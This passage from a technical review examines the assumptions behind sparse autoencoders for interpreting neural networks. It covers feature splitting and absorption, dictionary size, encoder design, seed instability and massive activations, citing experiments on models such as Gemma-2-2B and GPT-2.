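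Lee and colleagues propose checking an SAE by comparing the length of its code z with the length of the activation. If the directions are nearly at right angles, the two lengths should be close, so a large mismatch suggests that the latents are too active or not active enough. The check can't detect every error, because different codes can have the same length. For example, the codes (0, 0, 5) and (3, 4, 0) both have length 5, as does the activation (3, 4).

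### A network that draws animals

A thought experiment from an online discussion shows how badly the sparsity assumption could mislead. In it, a network draws animals on request. Its early layers identify the requested animal and describe it with fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. Its later layers draw from those numbers alone and have no separate variable for "giraffe". Given numbers that described a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

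Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on the later layers, using requests for many animals. All fifty numbers matter for every animal, so the correct description is not sparse. Assume the fifty attribute directions are at right angles and a giraffe has the value 1 on each. A code that lists the attributes has fifty active latents with a total value of 50. The activation has length √50, or about 7.1, so a single latent that points in the giraffe's direction can reconstruct it with a value of 7.1. The penalty is then about one-seventh as large, so the SAE uses the single "giraffe" latent. This code is slightly wrong for an unusually fat giraffe, but a larger dictionary can correct it with a "fat giraffe" latent.

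The giraffe latent would not look suspicious. It fires on giraffes and reconstructs them well. Intervening on it would probably work too, because moving the activation towards the giraffe's position changes all fifty numbers together and makes the drawing more like a giraffe. The researcher would conclude that the network represents each animal with its own feature. The best clue to the mistake might be an animal missing from the SAE's training data, which the network could draw but the SAE would have to represent as a strange mixture of other animals.

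This network has only one task, whereas a language model has a huge number, few of which are relevant to any one token. Suppose a model has 1,000 tasks, each with 1,000 items described by 50 variables. An SAE needs 50,000 latents to give every variable its own, and a million to give every item its own. A dictionary of 64,000 latents has room only for the variables, but one with a million has room for either. Sparsity could therefore be a good assumption about the model as a whole even if it is a bad one about each task, and the dictionary size might determine whether the SAE learns variables or items.

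The network might also use both kinds. In Bushnaq's version of the example, a language model stores a thousand animals as points in a space of fifty attributes. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, while others use furriness to work out whether a guest with allergies will be uncomfortable. A critic replied that an elephant in this model is just a common bundle of attributes, so the dictionary should contain only the attributes. Bushnaq answered that describing the model this way would make the circuit for elephant facts very hard to recognise, because it would appear to have fifty small connections and no clear purpose. This seems right for a network that has such circuits, and Bushnaq guesses that they are common in language models.

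### The dictionary has a chosen length

Nobody knows how many features a network has, so researchers cannot set the dictionary size to match. They usually make it large to try to catch as many features as possible. If it is still too small, the SAE has to omit features or merge them. If it is too large, the SAE can learn latents for combinations of features that the network represents separately. For example, a network might represent coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes, and an SAE with too large a dictionary might learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape. In the extreme case, an SAE could have one latent for every activation in its training data, which would be as sparse as possible but explain nothing. Enlarging the dictionary can also change the set of latents in less obvious ways, through feature splitting and absorption.

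A more basic objection is that the dictionary is finite and the number of possible concepts is probably infinite. If a concept is missing from the dictionary, the network may not represent it, or the SAE may have failed to find it. Researchers can investigate only by changing the SAE's settings and training it again, which takes a lot of compute. No one has established that SAEs reliably find a network's most general or most common concepts first.

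An unlimited supply of concepts doesn't imply that a network has unlimited features, because its activations have a fixed number of dimensions. But the limit may be very high. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng cite a classical result that if at most k of m features are active at once and any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to store them. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. So the objection is a good reason not to conclude that a network lacks a feature because the SAE has no latent for it, but it doesn't count against the latents that an SAE finds.

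Another objection is that SAEs are less unsupervised than researchers suggest. Nobody labels the features in advance, but researchers have expectations about what a good dictionary should contain. If a dictionary doesn't meet them, they adjust the settings or the data and train another. Over many rounds, this amounts to an informal kind of supervision. Their choice of training text also affects which features the SAE learns. SAEs trained on general text usually lack the good latents for a model's refusal of harmful requests that SAEs trained on chat conversations have.

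Choosing chat data gives no reason to doubt the refusal latents, because it is like putting the right part of a cell under the microscope. It is more worrying to choose among SAEs by how sensible their latents look, because sensible latents are then weaker evidence of success.

### Features point one way

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders give latents values of zero or more. This suits a feature like "this text is in French", which is either present to some degree or absent. It is less suited to a scale with two ends, such as negative to positive sentiment. A network could store the scale as one direction and use the sign to show which end applies, but an SAE would need two latents with opposite directions.

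Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, trace the restriction to non-negative values to the mathematics of the encoders. They start from a standard method for finding sparse codes, which repeatedly moves the code towards a better reconstruction and then adjusts it to reduce a penalty. One round of this method, with learned weights, gives one of the usual encoders, and the penalty determines which. A penalty on the sum of the values gives ReLU. A fixed penalty of λ for each active latent gives JumpReLU. Dropping a value u adds u²/2 to the error, so the method keeps a value only if it is larger than √(2λ). A limit of k active latents gives TopK. In all three cases, they have to add a separate rule that values cannot be negative, because sparsity does not require it.

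Without that rule, TopK becomes AbsTopK, which keeps the k values furthest from zero, positive or negative. In one AbsTopK SAE, one latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Zhu and colleagues also used the SAEs to steer models, changing their behaviour by adding a latent's direction to their activations. In one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised a safety score from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK and 79.1 for JumpReLU. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.3 to 75.9, a slightly smaller drop than with the other two.

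AbsTopK also reconstructed activations more accurately at most levels of sparsity. This is weaker evidence for two-way features than it seems, because a latent that can take either sign can represent two opposite directions. An SAE with such latents should reconstruct better than one with the same number of ordinary latents, even if the network has no two-way features. The steering results are more direct evidence, but the differences are small.

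The assumption that latents never take negative values is the easiest of these to check from the SAE's output. A researcher can look for pairs of latents that point in nearly opposite directions and never fire together. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that every such pair uses two dictionary entries for one scale. But a pair such as "male" and "female" might still be two features if different parts of the network respond to each. If negative values are allowed, the SAE may instead join two unrelated features because their directions happen to be nearly opposite.

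### What an encoder can pick out

An SAE could fail even if its decoder contained exactly the right directions, because the encoder must identify which of them are present. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, in which features are added into the activation as directions, from linear accessibility, in which a simple weighted sum can recover them. An SAE's encoder is a weighted sum followed by a simple rule, so it relies on something close to accessibility. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such an encoder may be too weak to find the best sparse code even when the dictionary is correct. Bricken and colleagues considered this weakness an advantage, and also reported that standard dictionary learning had serious problems with overfitting.

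*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out which concepts each kind of encoder can pick out. It describes an encoder as first computing a list of scores, v = W_enc x + b_enc, and then projecting v, which means replacing it with the nearest point in a set of permitted codes. For ReLU, the permitted codes are those without negative entries, so the scores (−1, −2, 5) from the worked example in the first part of this report become (0, 0, 5). TopK also allows at most k nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines the ReLU projection with another that turns each latent fully on or off.

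The permitted set determines the shape of a latent's receptive field, the region of activation space where the latent is on. A ReLU latent is on wherever its score is above zero, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For the latent to fire for only one concept, that concept's activations must be the only ones on that side. A TopK latent is on wherever its score is among the k highest, so its receptive field is made of wedges that spread out from a point. Hindupur and colleagues call this match between the encoder and the data a duality. The shape of the receptive fields determines how concepts must be arranged for the SAE to separate them.

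The SpaDE encoder was designed to make different assumptions. Each latent has a prototype, a learned point in activation space, and its score is minus the squared distance from the activation to that point, multiplied by a constant. The code is the list of numbers closest to the scores whose entries are at least zero and add up to one. Suppose the squared distances to three prototypes are 1, 2 and 5 and the constant is 0.5. The scores are then −0.5, −1 and −2.5, and the code is (0.75, 0.25, 0). If the activation were exactly at the first prototype and the others were at a squared distance of 2 or more, the code would be (1, 0, 0). As in TopK, whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' scores, but the number of active latents can vary.

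| Encoder | Where a latent is on | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest |
| JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary, moved by the threshold | The same as ReLU |
| TopK | A group of wedges | Concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of latents |
| SpaDE | A region around the prototype | Concepts are far apart in distance |

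Hindupur and colleagues first tested the encoders on clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. A straight line could easily separate a cluster far from the centre from the others, but any line that included a cluster near the centre also included part of another. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 when the latent fires on every point in a cluster and on no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did about equally well on both, though not very well on either, and the best SpaDE latents scored 1 on both.

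The next test used five clusters, of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, in a 128-dimensional space. TopK used the same number of latents, k, for all five, and its error on a cluster fell below 20% of the variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. For the 6-dimensional cluster, this happened at k = 8. The other encoders used more latents for clusters with more dimensions, and their error stayed below 20% on nearly all of them.

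The pattern was similar in two trained networks. The first was a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. TopK needed a different k to reconstruct each part of speech well, and only SpaDE had latents with a perfect F1. The second was DINOv2, applied to photographs from ten classes. With 200 latents, SpaDE had the highest F1 scores across the classes and reached 1 for four of them (tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump).

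These experiments show that the choice of encoder affects which concepts get a clean latent, but they don't establish that SpaDE is a better instrument for language models, and Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that it is. All the concepts they tested were mutually exclusive. For example, no image of a tench was also an image of a gas pump. An encoder that compares distances to prototypes works well when concepts form separate clusters, whereas SAEs were designed to find features that occur together and add. SpaDE also sometimes split a single cluster in two.

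*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a shorter account of the work, says that a latent will never activate for a concept of the wrong shape. The results support a weaker claim, since the ReLU latents did fire on the inner cluster but also fired on its neighbours. A latent that failed in this way would probably look like an ordinary polysemantic one, and a researcher might blame the network for mixing concepts that only the encoder had mixed. The account also rightly points out that the usual way to compare SAEs, by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, does not show which concepts they have missed.

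### The weak and strong feature hypotheses

How much these problems matter depends on what researchers want from an SAE. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished weak and strong versions of the linear representation hypothesis. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong version, that all or nearly all features are directions, much more speculative. Finding more features that are directions does little to confirm the strong version, because an SAE would find them even if the model also had features that are not directions.

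Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, thought they could be useful even if the strong hypothesis was false. A researcher who finds a latent for deception and confirms that the model uses it has learned something, whatever else the model contains. But some researchers had hoped to make models safe by listing all their features and checking that none is dangerous. That plan works only if the strong hypothesis is true and every direction has a meaning that people can understand on its own, which Smith treats as a separate assumption. For example, a network could use a direction to count the steps in an internal procedure, and the texts that activate it might have nothing obvious in common.

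Smith's main argument against the strong hypothesis is that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. A chess program may choose one move over another because it has searched two hundred moves ahead. It represents the decision somewhere, but it may not represent the reason in any single place. If a language model's goals were like this, a complete dictionary of its features could omit them. The argument shows only that this is possible.

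In a later review, Smith wrote that the essay had been too cautious and that its title should have said the strong hypothesis *is* wrong. Smith argued that the hypothesis leads to a regress, because if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must explain how the feature understands the concept. This is a good objection to treating a list of features as an explanation of understanding. It has less force against the more modest view that a network stores its variables as directions, which Smith calls more defensible but is still sceptical of. Smith now considers SAEs useful for exploration and approximation, but not for finding the network's true variables.

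### Whether any method could do without assumptions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argued that no method is free of assumptions, which is the best defence of SAEs. Someone who interprets neurons one at a time assumes that neurons are the right units. Principal component analysis, an older way to find directions in data, requires the directions to be at right angles, so it can never find more directions than there are dimensions. Activations alone cannot show which assumptions are right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without a further assumption. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* adds that sparse codes are generally not unique unless the dictionary meets certain conditions, such as having directions that overlap very little, and that nobody knows whether trained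 SAEs meet them.

Many of the assumptions behind SAEs are also explicit. The design specifies the penalty and the dictionary size, so a critic can change one of them and see what happens. Zhu and colleagues did this with the ban on negative values, and Mencattini and colleagues did it with the assumption that patches are independent. A researcher's intuition about what a neuron means would be much harder to test this way.

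This is a good reason to use SAEs, but it doesn't show that their assumptions are true, and not all of those assumptions were easy to see. The loss had implied independence between tokens from the start, but Lubana and colleagues had to derive this assumption before they could test it. Their replacement method predicts as much of each activation as it can from the preceding text, then looks for a sparse code only for the rest. It correctly handled garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest the wrong grammatical structure, while existing SAEs had significant trouble with them. The new method still assumes that the part of each activation that can't be predicted from context is unrelated from one token to the next, but this assumption is weaker than the old one, and researchers can test it in the same way.

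## How reported features change with dictionary size and training run

To test whether a setting such as dictionary size is shaping the latents, a researcher can change it, train a new SAE on the same network and compare the two sets of latents, much as Regnault changed the glass in his thermometers. The network stays fixed, so any difference comes from the SAE or its training.

### Feature splitting

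When Bricken and colleagues trained increasingly large dictionaries on the same layer, they found that a broad latent was often replaced by several narrower ones, which they called feature splitting. Their best-known example involves base64, a way of writing any computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A small dictionary had one latent for base64 text, and a larger one had three. One fired on letters and another on digits. The researchers could not explain the third until they noticed that it fired strongly on "ICAg", which is base64 for three spaces. They decoded its examples and found that every one was encoded plain text, usually computer code.

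The split also matched a difference in what the model predicts. The letter and digit latents make almost the same next tokens more likely, except that the digit latent makes another digit less likely. This makes sense because the tokenizer would have merged "7" and "8" into one token, "78".

Bricken and colleagues thought of a larger dictionary as having finer resolution. On this view, neither the smaller nor the larger dictionary is wrong, but the larger one shows more detail. The view makes it harder to say what the "true" features are. In January 2024, the same group wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, that they kept finding interpretable latents without clear evidence that these were the true ones. They found this less surprising given feature splitting.

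Later studies found that a larger dictionary does more than add resolution. Its narrow latents together sometimes fail to cover everything that the broad latent in a smaller dictionary covered, and some of its latents have no coarse version in the smaller dictionary.

### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether latents fire everywhere they should. They used a task with easily checked answers, naming the first letter of a word. A language model receives whole tokens rather than individual letters, so it can do this only if it has learned how tokens are spelled. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with an unfinished example, such as "dog has the first letter:". They recorded the activation at the word being asked about, in this case "dog".

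For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the activations best separates words starting with that letter from other words. They then looked for the latent whose direction was closest to the probe's, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Usually one or two latents clearly stood out. The probe is a useful reference because it does not assume sparsity and has no dictionary size. But like the SAE, it assumes that the information lies along a direction, so the comparison cannot test that assumption.

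None of the public SAEs tested on this model had latents that classified first letters as well as the probes did. At low L0, the latents seldom fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. At high L0, they fired on most of the right words but also on wrong ones.

One SAE had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It classified such words fairly well (F1 of 0.81), but it did not fire on the word "short". Instead, another latent fired, one that responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens. This latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly. It therefore added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction as the main latent would have.

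The researchers then checked whether the model used this information. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, while zeroing any other latent had little effect. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. So the model represented "short" as starting with S, using the same direction as for other S words. The SAE had moved that information into a latent that appears to represent only one word.

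Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption and reproduced it with artificial data built from four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. Using one latent instead of two makes the code sparser, which lowers the training loss. The effect was weaker when the specific feature sometimes occurred alone. When the specific feature came with the general one 95% of the time, the general latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

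Ordinary splitting is less troublesome than absorption. In another SAE, the researchers found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and one for words starting with a capital "L". Together these cover the letter, and a person could understand both from their examples. Absorption leaves a latent with a plausible label that fails to fire on some inputs the label covers. Latents are usually labelled from the inputs that activate them most, which cannot show these failures.

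To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first found the latent or latents that stand for a letter, adding another only if it raised the F1 by more than 0.03. They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of these latents. For each word, they estimated how much every active latent contributed to the model's answer. They counted a case of absorption if the latent that contributed most pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and contributed much more than the next. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

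Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including both ReLU and TopK designs and SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose as dictionaries became larger or codes became sparser. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured a mean absorption of about 5% in one Gemma-2-2B SAE with 16,000 latents. That SAE used almost 1,300 latents on an average token, far more than most, so the rate in a sparser SAE would probably be higher.

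Chanin and colleagues think their measure underestimates absorption, because it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed information or the main latent still fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the original word has little effect.

Such omissions are stronger evidence of an artefact than splitting is. A base64 latent that divides into three may just describe the same thing in finer detail, but a "starts with S" latent that omits "short" misdescribes a model that treats "short" like other S words. The researchers could detect the omission because spelling has a definite answer. Nobody has a complete list of the texts in which a model is being deceptive, so similar gaps in a "deception" latent would be much harder to find.

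### Incomplete and divisible dictionaries

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call these canonical units and test whether the units SAEs find are complete and atomic.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a smaller SAE is complete through SAE stitching, which adds latents to it from a larger SAE trained on the same activations. If an added latent lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE already had that information and the combined SAE now counts it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so the paper uses cosine similarity as a shortcut. In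 GPT-2 Small, latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction, and the paper classes these as novel.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these 657 fires on the phrase "make sure". When it fired, the error of the SAE containing it rose by 0.29 and the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, so the smaller SAE was missing something and not just describing it coarsely. Templeton and colleagues had earlier found a similar difference in Claude 3 Sonnet, where a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

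Some of the other latents resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, rather than being a finer version of just one. This suggests that the larger SAE had combined them, like the latents for coloured shapes in the earlier example. Leask and colleagues investigated this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a network's activations. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents to rebuild each of a GPT-2 SAE's 49,152 decoder directions from about four meta-SAE latents. The meta-SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split the latent for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

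These parts resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2. The researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because they chose the four wrong answers at random, and a description that mentions science and Germany is enough to tell Einstein from an arbitrary latent.

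The results show that many latents can be divided, but not that the network divides them. A meta-SAE, like any SAE, fits sparse sums to whatever data it receives. In the French cooking example, it could rebuild the direction (0.6, 0.8) as 0.6 times French plus 0.8 times cooking even if the network had a separate circuit for French cuisine. The meta-SAE also accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

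Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic units. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. Still, bigger dictionaries seem unlikely to produce such a set, because their larger SAEs both added missing information and combined latents that the smaller ones kept apart.

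### Nested dictionaries

If making the dictionary larger encourages absorption and combination, one remedy is to train several sizes together. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this with a design named after Russian nesting dolls. The researcher chooses a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, where mₙ is the full dictionary. For each size m, the decoder must rebuild the activation from the first m latents alone:

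x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ = the sum of zᵢ × (direction i) over the first m latents, plus the decoder offset

Training a nested dictionary reduces the reconstruction errors at all sizes together. Ghosh and colleagues used five nested sizes in their dictionaries of 65,536 latents. The smallest set has 2,048 latents, the next has 6,144 and the largest has all of them.

Matryoshka training penalizes absorption more than ordinary SAE training does. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. In an ordinary SAE, the "starts with S" latent can stay inactive on the word "short" because the "short" latent supplies the missing direction. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first 2,048 latents also have to reconstruct the activation without the "short" latent, and that reconstruction gets worse if "starts with S" is inactive.

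Matryoshka SAEs seem to reduce the problems they were designed to address. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) summarises results on Gemma-2-2B from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less absorption, splitting and combination than other designs, and their reconstructions were competitive. They also scored at or near the top on tests of finding a known concept in a few latents and removing one concept without damaging others. On these tests, their performance held steady or improved as the dictionary grew.

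However, the design adds the assumption that a network's features can be arranged from general to specific. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that the nested reconstructions encourage early latents to be general and later ones to specialise. This suits spelling, because every occurrence of the word "short" starts with S. It is less obviously right for features that overlap without either including the other, such as French and cooking. The researcher also has to choose a size for each nested dictionary instead of a single size. Finding broad latents followed by narrow ones in a Matryoshka SAE is weak evidence that the network itself is organised that way, because training would favour that order anyway.

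Martin-Linares and Ling add that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant or combined, and that the same ones are not guaranteed to appear in another training run. They tried to extract a stable core from a dictionary of about 65,000 latents. After each round of training, they kept the early latents that contributed most to the model's predictions, copied their encoder weights into a new SAE and retrained everything else. After seven rounds, 197 latents had contributed enough to be kept in the core in both of the last two rounds. This shows that these latents remain useful when the rest of the dictionary changes, but not that separate runs would find them, because each round started with the previous core's encoder weights already in place and frozen.

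### Training the same SAE twice

The remaining requirement for canonical units is uniqueness, which researchers can test by changing only the seed, an arbitrary number from which a computer generates an SAE's random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data with different seeds. In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on one component of Meta's Llama 3 8B model, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds.

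Paulo and Belrose saw the same phenomenon in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs. By Regnault's standard, this instability is a serious failure. ReLU SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a universal list of the features the model uses.

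In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied that agreement can be much higher. They match the latents of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize total cosine similarity, then average the similarity over the pairs. Two dictionaries with the same directions would score 1. TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, scored 0.80.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Paulo and Belrose counted the latents that recur, whereas Song and colleagues reported an average, which also gives credit for partial matches. Song and colleagues also used a smaller model and a dictionary one-eighth of the size, and they selected the most consistent settings for each design. Their score therefore shows what careful tuning can achieve rather than what is typical. The disagreement about designs is harder to explain. Song and colleagues found TopK more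 consistent than the standard ReLU SAE, perhaps partly because many latents in their ReLU SAEs hardly ever fired and these matched badly.

Rare latents were less consistent in the TopK SAEs too:

| Times a latent fires per million tokens | Number of latents | Average similarity to its match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
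| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Song and colleagues also checked whether similar directions have similar meanings. They had a language model describe both latents in a pair and rate how similar the descriptions were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above about 0.58, which made up 83% of the total, averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. Each average came from only 20 pairs, but the difference is large. A common latent is therefore fairly likely to reappear with the same meaning in a well-tuned SAE. A researcher studying something rare has more reason to train a second SAE to check.

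A latent that fails to reappear may still reflect something in the network. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to recur in a separately trained SAE. The unstable latents mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text, and each had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. But groups of them covered much the same low-dimensional regions of activation space from run to run. Each run may be dividing the same region into different latents. If so, the region is a property of the network, and the choice of latents within it depends on the run.

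### More training data

Two SAEs might also disagree because neither has seen enough data. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on three language models and four SAE designs. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. All the SAEs trained for the same number of steps, so they differed in the variety of their data but not in the length of their training.

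When an SAE's reconstructions replaced Gemma-2-2B's activations, the model's predictions were nearly as good with an SAE trained on 5 million tokens as with one trained on 500 million. The latents needed much more training data to stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both matched those of the same latent in the large-data SAE, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for each. In a BatchTopK SAE, 2% of latents were shared at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the figures were 28%, 41% and 47%.

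A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found a stable set of latents. Weak matches can also be misleading. In one moderately similar pair, one latent was for medical words, particularly about cancer, and the other was for mathematical expressions and code.

These figures may overstate how much two independent SAEs would share. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matching latents occupy the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights, which would make their latents more alike. The comparison also doesn't establish the highest agreement we could expect, since two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds would not agree perfectly either.

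More training data did not reliably reduce absorption. In the ReLU SAE with 16,000 latents mentioned above, mean absorption was 4.1% with 5 million tokens, 2.1% with 50 million and 5.3% with 500 million. One would expect this if absorption comes from the loss function rather than a shortage of examples.

The choice of data mattered as well as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to be as different from one another as possible. A language model could describe the latents from the varied samples more accurately in 79% of comparisons, but the reconstructions were worse. Selecting for variety favoured unusually long activation vectors, which with 5 million tokens were 29% longer on average than those in the full data. An SAE's latents can therefore become easier to label because its training data is less typical of the network's activations.

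### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that important latents were unstable in several models, not just rare ones. They ranked latents by how much the language model's predictions worsened when each was set to zero, then looked for the top 50 in an SAE trained with another seed. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 had no match, compared with about 27 expected for 50 latents chosen at random.

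The cause was that many language models produce a few enormous values, called massive activations, in particular dimensions and at particular tokens, often the first in a text. The models direct attention to these tokens when attending to others would not help. The values are so large that in the middle layers of the ten models tested, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction.

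A TopK SAE can rebuild a signal along one direction in many ways. Suppose the signal is (10, 0). One latent with the direction (1, 0) can rebuild it with a value of 10. Two latents with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also rebuild it with values of about 8.3 each, because their vertical parts cancel. TopK doesn't penalize large values, so when two latents can be active, the training objective favors neither solution. Separate runs learn different sets of partly aligned latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Each SAE had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active dictionary, and almost none reappeared in training with another seed.

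The example also shows why tiles look important. If a researcher sets one of the two latents to zero, the reconstruction changes from (10, 0) to about (5, 6.7) or (5, −6.7), which adds a large component in a direction unrelated to the original signal. Delisle and Tan confirmed this in four models. Removing only the part of a top latent outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage that removing the whole latent did. The large effect came mostly from disrupting the way the SAE's errors cancel out, but a researcher could easily have mistaken it for evidence that the model relied on that latent.

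They tested the explanation by adding a penalty on the sum of the latent values. In the example, the single latent's value is 10 and the pair's values sum to about 16.7, so the penalty favours the single latent. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. ReLU SAEs already have such a penalty, which may also be why Paulo and Belrose found them more stable than TopK SAEs.

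Another remedy is to remove the dominant direction from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred from 4–40% to 73–99.5%. The most important latents then recurred more often than average, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents contribute the most. In two Gemma models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, the top latents were already stable before this change.

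Massive activations also made the SAEs look more accurate than they were. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B accounted for 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction. However, massive activations do not explain all the disagreement between seeds. With or without the correction, only 44% to 68% of the latents in the whole dictionary recurred across seeds.

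### What comparing SAEs can settle

These comparisons show that a list of latents depends on the dictionary size, the sparsity, the seed and the data. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether a latent reported from one SAE appears in others. But a difference between two SAEs does not show that either is wrong. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data made from 80 features. Each SAE contained a good match for nearly every feature, with an average similarity of 0.95, yet the agreement between runs was only 0.77. Because each SAE had twice as many latents as it needed, it could represent the same feature in more than one acceptable way.

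Agreement between runs is also ambiguous, because it can come from the training loss rather than the activations. When Delisle and Tan added their penalty, the runs began to agree although the reconstructions were no better. The activations allowed both kinds of solution throughout, and the penalty determined which kind the runs reached. The same could happen with absorption. If a "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short" lowers the loss, SAEs trained with that loss may well agree on it, as microscopists once agreed about mesosomes.

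A researcher needs evidence from outside the SAEs to choose between two settings. Chanin and colleagues had such evidence because they knew how the words were spelled and could check which direction the model used. Without labels or a test on the network itself, comparing an ordinary SAE with a Matryoshka SAE shows only that they produce different features.

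## What mathematics says the training objective forces

Comparing trained SAEs can show that they differ, but often not why. Researchers can also work out mathematically what the best possible dictionary looks like under a given loss. If every optimal dictionary has some property regardless of the network, finding that property in a trained SAE is not evidence about the network.

### The arithmetic of absorption

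Suppose a network represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and "the word *short*" as the direction (0, 1). The second feature, the child, occurs only when the first, its parent, does. The activation for "snake" is then (1, 0), and the activation for "short" is (1, 1). An SAE whose two latents match the two features encodes "short" with the values 1 and 1, which add to 2.

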